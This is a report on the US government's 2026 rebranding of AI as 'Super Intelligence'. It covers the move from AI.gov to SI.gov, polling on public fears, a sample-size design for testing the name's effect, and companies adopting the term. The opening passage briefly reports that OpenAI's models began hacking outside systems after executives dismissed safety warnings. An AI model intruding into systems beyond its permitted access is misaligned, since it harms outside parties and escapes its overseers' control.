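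The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

Amodei's description was more realistic, judging by the news that day. While Altman was speaking, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More internal monitoring would not have helped much, since OpenAI's staff had apparently seen the danger. The accord's outside assessors and board might have helped by pressing the executives to listen, but the accord leaves it to the companies to make them effective.

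## From AI.gov to SI.gov, October 2026

The order of 29 September covers federal websites but sets no deadline for changing them. The White House replaced its own AI site with SI.gov, which almost certainly went online on 12 or 13 October 2026. By the end of the month, visitors to AI.gov saw the new site. Most of the programs on it began before the site was renamed.

### Who launched AI.gov

The Trump White House first launched AI.gov in March 2019, though some accounts credit the Biden administration. Nextgov's *White House Launches AI.gov* (2019), published on the day of the launch, describes a single address for all the federal government's AI initiatives and resources. Michael Kratsios, then the deputy chief technology officer, told an audience in Washington that it was "a real hub for all the AI projects being done across the agencies". OODA Loop's *White House Starts to Flesh Out AI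 Research Plan* (2019) is dated 20 March and describes the site as already open, so the site opened that day or shortly before. Trump had signed his first executive order on AI about five weeks earlier.

The Biden administration launched its version on 5 May 2021. The White House's press release, *The Biden Administration Launches AI.gov* (2021), may be the source of the mistake because its title suggests a first launch, but its opening sentence refers to "the new AI.gov". Biden's site offered policy documents, news from agencies and advisory boards, and information about the National AI Initiative, the research program Congress created in the same act that defines AI. Kratsios had talked about American leadership in 2019, while Biden's science office stressed the responsible use of "trustworthy" AI. In October 2023, when Biden signed his own AI order, the White House also used the site to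 recruit AI specialists for government jobs.

### The 2025 redesign

In 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles buildings, purchasing and shared technology for other agencies, had a different plan for the address. 404 Media's *GitHub is Leaking Trump's Plans to 'Accelerate' AI Across Government* describes early code that the agency had posted on a public code-sharing site. The code was for a website called "ai.gov" and a software interface, both meant to help agencies use AI, with a feature that would show how much a particular government team was using it. The planned launch date was 4 July. The agency released a similar service in August at USAi.gov.

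AI.gov became the home of the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, the day of Trump's first known public complaint about the word "artificial". According to TheWrap's *Trump White House Launches AI Website, Shares Plan for ‘Global Dominance’*, the White House used the new site to promise to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", expand the electric grid, and stop foreign adversaries such as China from "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

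The White House seems to have paid little attention to the front page after the relaunch, and it was badly out of date before anyone told the White House to rename the site. A copy from June 2026, *AI Action Plan*, lists nine executive orders, the latest signed on the day of the relaunch. The list leaves out the November 2025 order that created the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI, and the December 2025 order against state AI laws.

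### When SI.gov went online

AI.gov did not change in the first days after the order. On 2 October, the day the order appeared in the Federal Register, the page used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence", according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), a dated log of how the government has carried out the order. An archived copy from 8 October still had the old title.

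The earliest known copy of SI.gov is from 13 October. The page carries no launch date, but the names of the image files on the White House site narrow it down. AI.gov and SI.gov were both built with Webflow, a commercial website builder that gives every project and uploaded file a 24-character identifier. The first eight characters record the time in seconds since the start of 1970, written in base 16. The identifier of the SI.gov project begins with 6accf825, or 1,791,817,765 in decimal, which corresponds to 11:09 a.m. in Washington on Monday 12 October 2026. The preview picture that social networks show beside a link to the site was uploaded at 11:51 a.m.

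These are upload times, and a site can stay unpublished for weeks after its files are uploaded. As a rough check, the same calculation dates the creation of the AI.gov project to 9 July 2025 and the latest image on its school competition page, *Presidential AI Challenge*, to 22 July, one day before the relaunch. For SI.gov, the gap between upload and publication was at most a day or so, because the copy from 13 October already has the preview picture. The method cannot rule out an earlier placeholder page at the same address, but the site as visitors know it opened on 12 October, a federal holiday, or on 13 October.

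The school competition may explain the timing. On 14 October, Alwihda Info's *États-Unis : Melania Trump lance le Défi présidentiel de la super-intelligence 2027* (2026) reported that the first lady had opened the 2027 edition under the new name, and SI.gov had a sign-up button for it from the start. On 2 October, the competition page on AI.gov still listed registration for 2026 as closed.

Kratsios announced SI.gov in a post on X and argued that the new name would ease fears about jobs and safety. He had also promoted the original AI.gov seven years earlier.

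### What happened to the old address

AI.gov now leads to the new site. When Inside the Suits loaded AI.gov again on 29 October, the page had SI.gov's title and did not use "AI" anywhere. AI.gov may redirect browsers to SI.gov, or both addresses may serve the same page. A visitor could tell which only from the address bar.

The White House seems to have edited AI.gov shortly before replacing it. A copy of AI.gov from 13 October, the same date as the earliest copy of SI.gov, has the old site's structure with some of the words changed.

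The main White House website took longer to change. On 5 October its menu still read "Lead the World in AI". By 29 October the menu read "Lead the World in SI" and linked to SI.gov, although one link labeled "AI.Gov" remained. The site also lists SI.gov among the initiatives at the foot of its pages.

SI.gov, which presents the administration's AI policy, is easy to confuse with America.gov, the site for reaching federal services. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the promise that America.gov would turn "29,000 websites into one".

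### Three versions compared

| | AI.gov, June 2026 | AI.gov with SI branding, 13 October 2026 | SI.gov, 13 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | "President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan" (as checked on 2 October) | "SI Strategy and Action Plan" | "America's Super Intelligence Initiatives" |
| Headline | "AI Action Plan" | Rewritten | "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." |
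| Action Plan | Main subject of the page, with its three policy pillars | Still in the title, and still linked | Absent from the front page and the menu |
| Executive orders | Nine, with official titles and dates | No list | Three, with short new names |
| Initiatives | AI education, Presidential AI Challenge, Pledge to America's Youth (menu of 2 October) | "AI Education" and "Presidential AI Challenge" keep their old names | "SI Education", "Presidential SI Challenge", Pledge to America's Youth |
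| Links | Action Plan, White House, news | A "Read the Executive Order" button leads to the Action Plan | White House, news, the three initiatives |

The middle version seems to have been edited in a hurry. The editor labeled a button "Read the Executive Order" but left it linked to the Action Plan, which uses the old name.

The biggest omission from SI.gov is the Action Plan, which was the main subject of AI.gov and was linked from both the menu and the foot of the page. SI.gov's menu keeps the other items (home, education and the school competition). The order lets the plan keep its official title, "America's AI Action Plan". Leaving it off the site avoided the choice between printing the old abbreviation and renaming a published strategy. That may be why it was omitted, or the White House may simply have wanted to promote newer programs.

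SI.gov keeps some of the old front page's text but drops the plan's name. In the June copy of *AI Action Plan*, the White House wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards" and gain economic and security benefits. On SI.gov, the sentence begins "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem" and is otherwise almost the same. The site also keeps, with small changes, a line about a new golden age of innovation and human flourishing.

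The headline changed more, from a race to achieve "global dominance in artificial intelligence" to a race "for Super Intelligence". The order's definition of Super Intelligence includes spam filters, which the United States already has, so a race for it makes little sense. Many readers will think the government is trying to build a machine that surpasses people, which the White House may or may not have intended. The old wording was clearer, because a country can compete for dominance in a technology that everyone already uses.

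Of the nine orders on the June page, SI.gov features two, those on exporting American AI and on permits for data centers. It adds the Genesis Mission, which is a real update, since the old list had omitted it. The seven orders that no longer appear by name are:

- the two from Trump's first term, signed in February 2019 and December 2020;
- the order of 20 January 2025 that revoked Biden's AI order along with many others;
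- "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", of 23 January 2025;
- an April 2025 order on federal purchasing in general;
- the April 2025 order on AI education, although SI.gov promotes the programs that came out of it;
- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", of July 2025.

The line introducing the three featured orders mentions "clearing barriers in January 2025" and "frontier security in 2026", which are probably references to the fourth order on this list and Executive Order 14409. The order that created the name Super Intelligence is not among the three.

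SI.gov is less useful than AI.gov as a reference. The old page was out of date, but it gave the exact titles and dates of orders, so readers could look up the text. SI.gov is more like an advertisement, with large slogans, an email sign-up form and a quotation in which Trump calls the United States "the Leader in SI".

### Old programs with new names

All the programs on SI.gov began as AI programs.

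| Earlier name or description | On SI.gov |
|---|---|
| "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", order of 23 July 2025 | "The American SI Stack" |
| "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure", order of 23 July 2025 | "Data Center Infrastructure", for the centers that "power Super Intelligence" |
| The Genesis Mission, an AI initiative | The same name, now the "flagship SI-for-Science initiative" |
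| White House task force on AI education | "White House Task Force SI Education" |
| Presidential AI Challenge | "Presidential SI Challenge" |

The export order is the clearest example. The 2025 order is about selling allies the full "stack" a country needs to run AI, from chips to models and technical standards. SI.gov describes the same policy but calls it "The American SI Stack". A foreign official who searches the Federal Register for that phrase will not find the order, because its legal title still contains "AI".

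The Genesis Mission kept its name because the name never contained "AI", but its description changed. In late 2025 The Spectator's *Michael Kratsios* described the mission as an initiative to boost "America's artificial intelligence capabilities", and noted that Trump's team compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. According to SI.gov, the mission brings together 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the Energy Department's laboratories.

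The school programs come from the April 2025 education order. According to *Melania Trump details "super intelligence" initiative for American students* (Giella, 2026), that order made it federal policy to teach students about AI and train teachers to use it in class. The competition has changed in substance as well as in name. The 2026 edition asked students to study, develop or use an AI method to tackle a problem in their community, and asked educators to find creative ways to teach AI. The 2027 edition also invites whole schools to become "SI ready", and Alwihda Info reports that they can earn a new official label.

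The National Science Foundation is offering funding in support of what its notice calls "the second annual Presidential SI Challenge". This wording applies the new name to the first challenge as well, although the 2026 edition ran from start to finish as the Presidential AI Challenge.

None of this breaks the order, which requires the White House to use the new name on new websites such as SI.gov. The order does not require anyone to apply the name retroactively, but the White House had already done so. Inside the Suits points out that the fact sheet of 29 September refers to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026 and to the "SI policies" of the Biden administration, which never used the term. The State Department was more careful, and the cable that DiMolfetta and Heckman describe leaves historical records unchanged.

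The White House could have avoided most of the confusion by printing each order's official title under its new name. Even SI.gov still links to an address containing the old abbreviation. Under the Pledge to America's Youth, companies offer resources for what the site now calls "SI education", but the site's link to the pledge leads to a White House page whose address ends in "edai".

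## Kratsios's case that a new name would ease fears about jobs and safety

When Michael Kratsios announced SI.gov on X, he argued that calling the technology Super Intelligence would give it a fresh image and ease people's worries about jobs and safety. Trump had given a different reason in his order, arguing that the name was more accurate.

Surveys and experiments can test Kratsios's claim that a new name would ease fears, and most of the evidence so far is against it. Names affect what people think of a technology, but "super intelligence" looks like a poor choice for calming people, and few Americans seem to want it.

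### Accuracy and reassurance

Kratsios had treated fear as an obstacle before. In a talk in Austin in April 2025, a few weeks after the Senate confirmed him, he faulted the Biden administration for a "spirit of fear" (Fortune, 2025). When a reporter pressed him in March 2026 on voters' worries about jobs, child safety and AI's effect on daily life, he kept returning to Trump's ratepayer pledge, which is about electricity bills (Axios, *Kratsios says Trump AI push won't raise power bills*, 2026). The pledge may reassure people who live near data centers, but it doesn't address fears of losing a job.

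Kratsios gave a better answer on safety in May, in a public conversation that the Milken Institute (2026) transcribed. Anthropic's Mythos model had proved very good at finding weaknesses in software, and he wanted defenders to use it to find and patch them before attackers could exploit them. He said the country had to build out AI, but "in a responsible way where individual Americans are not negatively impacted".

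Kratsios argued for the name only briefly in October, and his office does not seem to have developed the argument in an official statement. Its list of releases on the White House site has nothing about SI.gov between his remarks at a science summit on 9 October and an agreement with Finland on 29 October. On SI.gov's front page, the White House instead promises to win a race, a message poorly suited to calming people who think AI is moving too fast.

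The order also goes beyond accuracy. In a passage that Hendrix quotes, Trump wrote that federal terminology should reflect both the technology's "transformative capabilities" and "the limitless opportunities they create for the American people". Although the mention of capabilities is a claim of accuracy, the mention of opportunities is promotion, and Kratsios could fairly say that he was only drawing out what it implied.

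But convincing people that the new name is accurate can make them more worried. For example, an office worker might not worry about AI because they think it is an overrated toy. If the government persuades them that "super" is the accurate word, they will conclude that the technology is more powerful than they thought and have a new reason to worry about their job. Trump said on 29 September that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, replied that most Americans already agree that AI is no hoax, and that this is why they are so worried.

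Trump has come close to conceding that the word "super" can be alarming. Giella reports that on Friday 4 December he again called the new name more accurate, but said it "might be too super" at times and called for a little care.

### What Americans are afraid of

Worries about AI are widespread in the United States. In the AP-NORC poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of Republicans and Democrats, said AI was developing too fast. Another 8% said it was developing too slowly.

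Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 March, found that 7 in 10 Americans expect AI to cut jobs, and that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. More people also saw harm than good in AI's effects on their daily lives and education, though they were divided about health care.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data reported that figure in November in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, which compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive answers in every one.

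The wording of such questions strongly affects the results. In a March 2025 YouGov poll, which the Future of Life Institute cites, only 37% were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Eighteen months of alarming news probably explain some of the gap between that figure and Quinnipiac's 73%. But Quinnipiac asked about a threat to survival, which is less extreme than the end of the human race, and its total includes people who were only somewhat concerned. YouGov also found 74% concerned that AI would concentrate power in technology companies, a fear that is neither about jobs nor, in the usual sense, about safety.

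Milder feelings are common too. Between 31 March and 2 April 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adults how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose as many answers as they liked. "Cautious" got 54%, "concerned" 47% and "skeptical" 38%. If a new name helps at all, it will probably help most with people like these, who may be easier to reassure than people who expect AI to kill everyone.

Fears about jobs and fears about survival also differ in how likely people think the outcome is. Most people who say that AI will cut jobs expect it to, while someone very concerned about human survival may think a catastrophe unlikely, perhaps 5%, and still find that risk intolerable. A new name would therefore have to change people's expectations to ease the fear about jobs, but it might ease the fear about survival just by making people think about the subject less often.

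### The argument in four premises

Kratsios's conclusion follows only with some further assumptions. Spelled out, in words that are a reconstruction and not his own, the argument runs:

1. People's fears about AI depend partly on its name.
2. "Super" has better associations than "artificial".
3. Better associations make people less worried about jobs and safety in particular.
4. The public will hear the new name and adopt it.

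If all four hold, the new name will ease fears about jobs and safety. If any of them fails completely, it won't, or at least not for the reason he gave.

### Names do change opinions

There is good evidence that people judge the same technology differently under different names. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer, Hunsicker, Feldkamp and colleagues (2022) asked laypeople about automated decision-making systems and varied only the term, using "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence" among others. In an experiment with 397 people, the term affected which properties people saw in a system, such as its complexity. In another with 622 people, it affected how they evaluated a system at work, including how much they trusted it. The researchers warned that companies and officials could choose terms to influence the public, which is more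 or less what Kratsios proposed.

Later work suggests that mentioning "artificial intelligence" in advertising puts buyers off. Cicek, Gursoy and Lu (2024) showed people product descriptions that differed only in whether they mentioned artificial intelligence. In one experiment the product was a television. People who read the AI version trusted the product less and were less inclined to buy it, and the effect was stronger for risky purchases such as medical devices. This gives Kratsios only limited support, because such experiments typically compare "artificial intelligence" with a bland phrase like "high-tech" rather than a stronger term like "Super Intelligence".

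Political surveys better show how much a name can matter. Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz (2011) asked 2,267 Americans whether a change in the world's temperature was really happening, using the term "global warming" for half of them and "climate change" for the other half. 74% said it was real when it was called "climate change", compared with 68% when it was called "global warming". Nearly all of the difference came from Republicans, 60% of whom said "climate change" was real, compared with 44% for "global warming". Democrats answered almost the same way for both terms.

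Other wording changes have had much larger effects. In American surveys from the 1980s, under a quarter of respondents said that the government spent too little on "welfare", but more than 60% said that it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Those phrases differ in meaning as well as tone, because "welfare" brings to mind particular programs and stereotypes about who uses them. Kratsios wanted to change only the name, so the climate experiment is the closer comparison, and a change of about five points would be a respectable success for him.

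An unfamiliar name can also appear to ease people's worries when they simply don't know what it refers to. In September 2013, CNBC asked half of a sample of about 800 Americans for their opinion of "Obamacare" and the other half for their opinion of the "Affordable Care Act", which is the same law. Opposition was lower under the official name, at 37% instead of 46%, but so was support, at 22% instead of 29%, because 30% of people didn't know what the Affordable Care Act was. If a poll ever finds less worry about "Super Intelligence" than about AI, the first thing to check will be how many people answered "don't know".

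### Whether "super" sounds better

The consumer experiments partly support Herbert Simon's old complaint about the word "artificial", since the full phrase "artificial intelligence" now seems to put some buyers off. "Super" is a cheerful word in ordinary speech, as in "supermarket" and "superhero". If people took the new name that way, it might well improve their mood.

But "super" is paired with "intelligence", and pollsters had used the phrase before Trump did. In September 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favors stronger regulation. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports that one question was "whether regulation should have the goal of delaying super intelligence", and that 63% thought regulation should actively prevent it.

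The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, got a similar result two years later. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Future of Life Institute reports that 64% wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% favored fast development without regulation. Respondents rated human extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power highest among possible reasons for not developing advanced AI.

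Both sponsors wanted results like these, and a sponsor's choice of questions can tilt the answers. Kratsios's side could also object that people in these surveys were reacting to a description of machines far more capable than humans, and that the words "super intelligence" might have sounded pleasant without it. The surveys can't rule that out. Still, for the name to reassure people, the White House would have to keep them from learning its usual meaning. The term has meant machines like these for decades, and anyone who looks it up or reads a newspaper article about it will find that meaning.

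Americans also don't seem to like the new name much. In a YouGov poll from the last week of September 2026, which Lawler cites, 53% considered "artificial intelligence" the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". Unlike Trump's polls on Truth Social, this one included the old name as an option.

Kratsios could fairly reply that people nearly always prefer the familiar name at first. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people tend to like words and pictures more after seeing them repeatedly, and YouGov asked its question only days after most respondents could have heard the new name. A person might also prefer "artificial intelligence" for its clarity and still feel a little happier when reading "super intelligence". So the 9% is weak evidence about what people associate with each name, though it is fairly strong evidence that the public did not already want a new one.

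Litt (2026), in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, objects that the language people use about AI already puts far too much emphasis on intelligence and far too little on artifice. If he is right, "artificial" is useful because it reminds people that companies made these systems and that people can change them. That is also comforting, because something that engineers built and can switch off is less frightening than a superior mind.

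### From a better name to less worry

Suppose that people did come to like the name. It is less clear that they would then worry less about losing their jobs.

The best support for Kratsios is research on the affect heuristic, the habit of judging a thing's risks by one's general feeling about it. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson (2000) found that people who were told only that a technology such as nuclear power had high benefits also tended to judge its risks to be lower. A warmer feeling about AI could affect opinions about jobs and safety in the same way.

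The word "super" suggests strength more than kindness, which is a problem for Kratsios's case because people who worry about jobs fear that the machine will be good at their work. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 adults to compare AI with humans. On questions requiring factual knowledge, 44% thought AI was better and 18% thought it was worse. Opinions on complex reasoning were closer, at 33% and 28%. On creativity, 25% thought AI was better and 37% thought it was worse. A designer who believes that AI is bad at creative work has some protection against worry about the future, and a name implying that AI is better than people at everything would undermine that belief.

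The same goes for safety, because a superior machine that misbehaves might be impossible to stop, while a weak one would only be a nuisance. People who fear for human survival mostly doubt that AI will share human goals, and that doubt is more worrying when the AI is more capable. Kratsios's defenders could answer that people trust very capable pilots and surgeons more than mediocre ones, but people also assume that those pilots and surgeons want to keep them safe.

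People can like a technology and still worry about it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, people who knew more about AI tended to see more of both its benefits and its dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards. This is a correlation, and perhaps worried people read more about AI, but it fits poorly with the idea that the fear is a superficial reaction to a bad name.

The new name is most likely to ease the fears of people who feel vaguely uneasy about AI and have not thought much about why. It would have the least effect on someone whose employer has just replaced half a department with AI.

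### Who would adopt the name

The new name can only calm people who hear or use it. Trump can reach a very large audience, and the federal government can put "SI" on websites, press releases and school competitions. Kratsios's most promising route is through schools, since children who learn the new name there may never acquire their parents' associations with the old one, but this takes years.

For now, the people most willing to say "SI" are probably those who needed the least reassurance. In the July poll, YouGov also found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI and to expect it to have good effects on society. Republicans are presumably more likely to adopt a name Trump chose, too. Trump has made matters worse by calling anyone who doesn't use the term "the enemy", as Giella reports. Many of his opponents will now avoid the name, whatever they think of the technology.

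The new name's effect on public worry would depend on how many people adopted it. As a rough illustration, suppose it lowered worry about jobs by five points among people who adopted it, and that 9% of the public did so, the share who told YouGov they preferred it. Worry in the whole population would fall by 0.05 × 0.09, or less than half a percentage point, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. If half the public adopted it, worry would fall by 2.5 points. That would be a worthwhile reduction, but about two-thirds of Americans would still expect AI to cut jobs.

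John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to attract interest, and its bad associations came later, from films, layoffs and warnings by the people who build the systems. If everyone starts saying "SI", newspapers will report that people have lost their jobs to SI, and the new name will pick up the same associations. The psychologist Steven Pinker named this process the "euphemism treadmill". Lawler similarly expects that AI "by any other name will likely seem as scary".

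Kratsios might reply that even a temporary effect is useful, for instance if it lasts long enough to get data centers approved. That may be true, but voters who later felt officials had misled them could become harder to reassure.

### A survey that could settle most of it

A fairly simple experiment could test whether the name affects fears about jobs and safety. A pollster would take a random sample of adults, split it at random into two groups, and ask both the same questions. One group would read "artificial intelligence" and the other "Super Intelligence". For example:

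- Do you think that [name] will increase the number of jobs in the United States, reduce it, or make little difference?
- How concerned are you, if at all, that [name] could threaten human survival?

Because chance alone decides who reads which name, a large difference between the groups would have to come from the name. The pollster needs enough people to tell such a difference from luck. When the two shares are near 50%, the usual formula is

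n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.960 + 0.842)² / d²

where n is the number of people in each group, p is the share giving an answer (0.5) and d is the difference worth detecting (0.05, or five points). The 1.960 keeps the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist at 5%. The 0.842 gives the survey an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference that does exist, which statisticians call 80% power. The result is 2 × 0.25 × 7.85 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 people in each group and 3,140 in all.

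The required number rises steeply as the effect gets smaller, because halving the difference quadruples the sample.

| Difference to detect | People in each group | People in all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 390 | about 790 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 | about 3,140 |
| 3 points | about 4,360 | about 8,720 |
| 2 points | about 9,810 | about 19,630 |

An ordinary national poll of 1,100 people, split in half, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 8.4 points and is less likely to detect a smaller one. It would probably miss an effect the size of the one in the climate experiment. Pollsters also weight their samples to match the population, which makes the estimates less precise, so a careful pollster might want 2,000 people in each group.

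Three additions would make the results easier to interpret. The first is a group that reads a neutral name such as "machine intelligence". If worry fell just as much in that group, the benefit would come from dropping "artificial", and Kratsios would have no argument for "super". The pollster should also give half the people in every group a short description of the technology, including chatbots and spam filters, and the other half only the name. The description would ensure that people judge the same thing, because some who see only the name will answer about a machine that surpasses humans, the usual meaning of "super intelligence". Finally, the pollster should report "don't know" answers separately, because of what happened with the Affordable Care Act.

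Kratsios's argument would hold up if worry about both jobs and safety were clearly lower under "Super Intelligence" and the drop did not come from people who didn't know what the term meant. If the two groups gave the same answers, the name could still have a small effect, but not a five-point one, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 points. If worry were higher under the new name, the White House would be making its own problem worse. That seems at least as likely as the result Kratsios hopes for, given what people said about superintelligence in 2023 and 2025.

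Comparing the name's effect across parties would take a much larger survey. To detect a five-point difference between its effect on Republicans and its effect on Democrats, a pollster would need about 3,140 people for each combination of party and name, or more than 12,500 in all. Pollsters would have to repeat the questions over months or years to learn whether the public adopts the name and how long any effect lasts.

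### Calming a fear and reducing a risk

Even if the name worked as Kratsios hoped, it would change only how people feel. Whether that is good depends on whether their fears are justified.

Medicine has a famous example of a justified name change. MRI scanners use a technique that chemists knew as nuclear magnetic resonance. In the 1980s doctors dropped the word "nuclear", partly because it frightened patients. The fear was mistaken, since the scanners use magnets and radio waves, not ionizing radiation. The new name removed a false belief, and more patients could benefit from the scans.

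Some fears about AI may come from the name. A patient who refuses a good diagnostic tool because "artificial" sounds fake is worse off, and a gentler name could help. But people who expect AI to cut jobs are making a prediction about the economy. Economists disagree about that prediction, and a new name is not evidence either way. An accountant who stops worrying because of the name, and so doesn't retrain or save, will be worse off if the jobs disappear. Public worry is also one reason companies and politicians take safety precautions. If the worry fades while the danger stays the same, people may end up less safe.

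Critics made this complaint from the beginning. On 25 September, Novak (2026) pointed out in *This Was Trump's Big Week to Take Action on AI* that Trump had just hosted the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and several AI executives at the same state dinner, and could have used the occasion to work out safeguards. Trump wrote instead that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In November, The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) described the new name as a distraction from AI's very human problems.

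Novak's charge that Trump had done nothing but rename AI was out of date four days later, when six companies signed the accord. If they keep its voluntary promises, they could lower the risk itself, as could the software patching that Kratsios described in May. A government can rename a technology and also make it safer, and renaming takes little effort. It becomes a problem only if officials settle for calming voters instead of making the systems safer. The accord and the patching would also give Kratsios a more persuasive answer to people's worries than a new name.

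On Friday 13 November, a fault grounded every flight in the United States. A reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be involved. According to Hendrix's transcript, Mullin answered, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," and added that "you just cannot rule out anything at this point".

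## Which companies took up the name, and when

The order binds only federal agencies, but a few companies adopted the name "Super Intelligence" within two weeks. By the end of October 2026, Salesforce had renamed a product, SpaceX had put the name in a report to investors, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was using it in essays and letters. Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent company) still said "AI" when they reported their results.

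It would be natural to suppose that these companies followed SI.gov, but the dates rule that out.

| Date | Who | What happened | Kind of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Three founders start the company | Company name, older than Trump's campaign |
| 30 June 2025 | Meta | Mark Zuckerberg creates Meta Superintelligence Labs | Division name, older than Trump's campaign |
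| 29 September 2026 | **Trump** | **Signs the order** | |
| 29 September | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (SpaceX, Tesla) | Both correct themselves from "AI" to the new name at the White House | Speech |
| 4 October | Musk | Says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI | Announced renaming |
| 9 October | Marc Benioff (Salesforce) | Renames AIForce as SIForce | Product name |
| 10 October | Nadella | Publishes an essay that says "super intelligence" four times | Writing |
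| By 11 October | Jeff Bezos (Project Prometheus) | Tells Fox News that he likes "SI" | Speech |
| 12 or 13 October | **The White House** | **Opens SI.gov** | |
| 14 October | Huang | Defends the name on Bloomberg | Speech |
| 20 October | SpaceX | Reports results for a "Super Intelligence" segment | Securities filing |
| 21 October | Musk | Says both "AI" and "SI" on Tesla's earnings call | Speech |
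| Late October | Zuckerberg | Promises everyone a personal superintelligence on Meta's earnings call | Speech, probably in the older sense |
| By 31 October | Nadella | Uses "SI" eight times in a letter to shareholders | Writing |

Huang, Musk, Benioff, Nadella and Bezos had used the name before the site opened. Zuckerberg is the only one to have joined them since, and he was probably repeating a phrase he had used in 2025. SI.gov may have helped keep the name in the news, but it does not seem to have led any new company to adopt it.

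The order and Trump's pressure are much more likely causes. Lawler reports that Musk caught himself saying "AI" at the White House on 29 September and switched to "SI". Huang also slipped once, and told the audience, "I am going to get good at this." Neither man was used to saying "SI". Other executives who appeared with Trump that day kept saying "AI".

Trump raised the pressure on 8 October with his post calling people who still said "artificial intelligence" the enemy. Benioff's announcement came hours later, according to InternetUA's *Керівники технокомпаній підтримали пропозицію Трампа називати ШІ «суперінтелектом»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge.

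### SpaceXSI and SIForce

Musk had merged his AI company, xAI, into SpaceX a few months earlier, according to Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026), so the unit already had its second name of the year. He announced the third in an exchange on X. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI* (2026), Musk posted "No more AI", adding that SI was better, and when a user asked whether SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, he said it would. Reuters' *Elon Musk Says He Will Rename SpaceXAI To SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that he gave no timeline.

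The change seems to have been only partly complete by the end of October. SpaceX had renamed the AI business "Super Intelligence" in its financial reports, not "SpaceXSI". A company also has to change a unit's brand and legal name separately from its name in financial reports. In mid-November Hendrix still described the switch to SpaceXSI as something Musk had said he would do.

Salesforce, which sells business software, moved faster. On 9 October Benioff declared on X that "the era of Super Intelligence is here" and that AIForce was now called SIForce. AIForce was the company's platform for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. Stan (2026) notes in *Salesforce renames AIForce to SIForce after Trump's push* that the new name covers only that platform. The company is still called Salesforce.

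Renaming one product is fairly cheap, but OpenAI and Scale AI have "AI" in their company names and would have to change their contracts, trademarks and web addresses to follow Trump completely. Stan reports that neither company answered when Business Insider asked about it.

### The name in a securities filing

SpaceX went furthest in adopting the name. Companies listed in the United States file a report every quarter with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the chief executive and finance chief must personally certify it. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison, so companies word their filings more carefully than their chief executives word posts on X.

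SpaceX renamed its AI segment Super Intelligence in its filing for the third quarter of 2026. The segment's revenue was $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The financial press picked up the label at once. *SpaceX's AI segment now drives more than half its revenue* (Rogers, 2026) used "Super Intelligence revenue" in its subheading but kept "AI" in its headline.

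SpaceX's Super Intelligence segment includes much that is not superintelligence in the usual sense, such as revenue from leasing computers. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes the segment's growth to computing leases, the purchase of the coding company Cursor, Musk's chatbot Grok, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX also applies the name to the $813 million from the third quarter of 2025, before Trump had proposed any replacement for "artificial intelligence".

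The heading does not make the filing misleading, as long as the filing explains what the segment does. Using the name doesn't mean the company owns a machine smarter than people. But a filing commits SpaceX to the name more than a post would. Investors compare segments from one quarter to the next, so SpaceX would have to explain the change to them if it changed the name back.

### What the executives said on their earnings calls

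Hendrix cites CNBC's 30 October review of the latest quarterly earnings calls as evidence that Zuckerberg had taken up Trump's term. A day later, the Korean news site iNews24 covered the same round of results in more detail in *"AI 대신 SI"…트럼프 압박에 용어 바꾸는 美 빅테크* (문, 2026).

Musk used "AI" again on Tesla's 21 October call, 17 days after posting "No more AI" on X. He said the company's humanoid robot was not yet really using any advanced AI or SI. He may have meant the two terms as synonyms or as two levels of ability.

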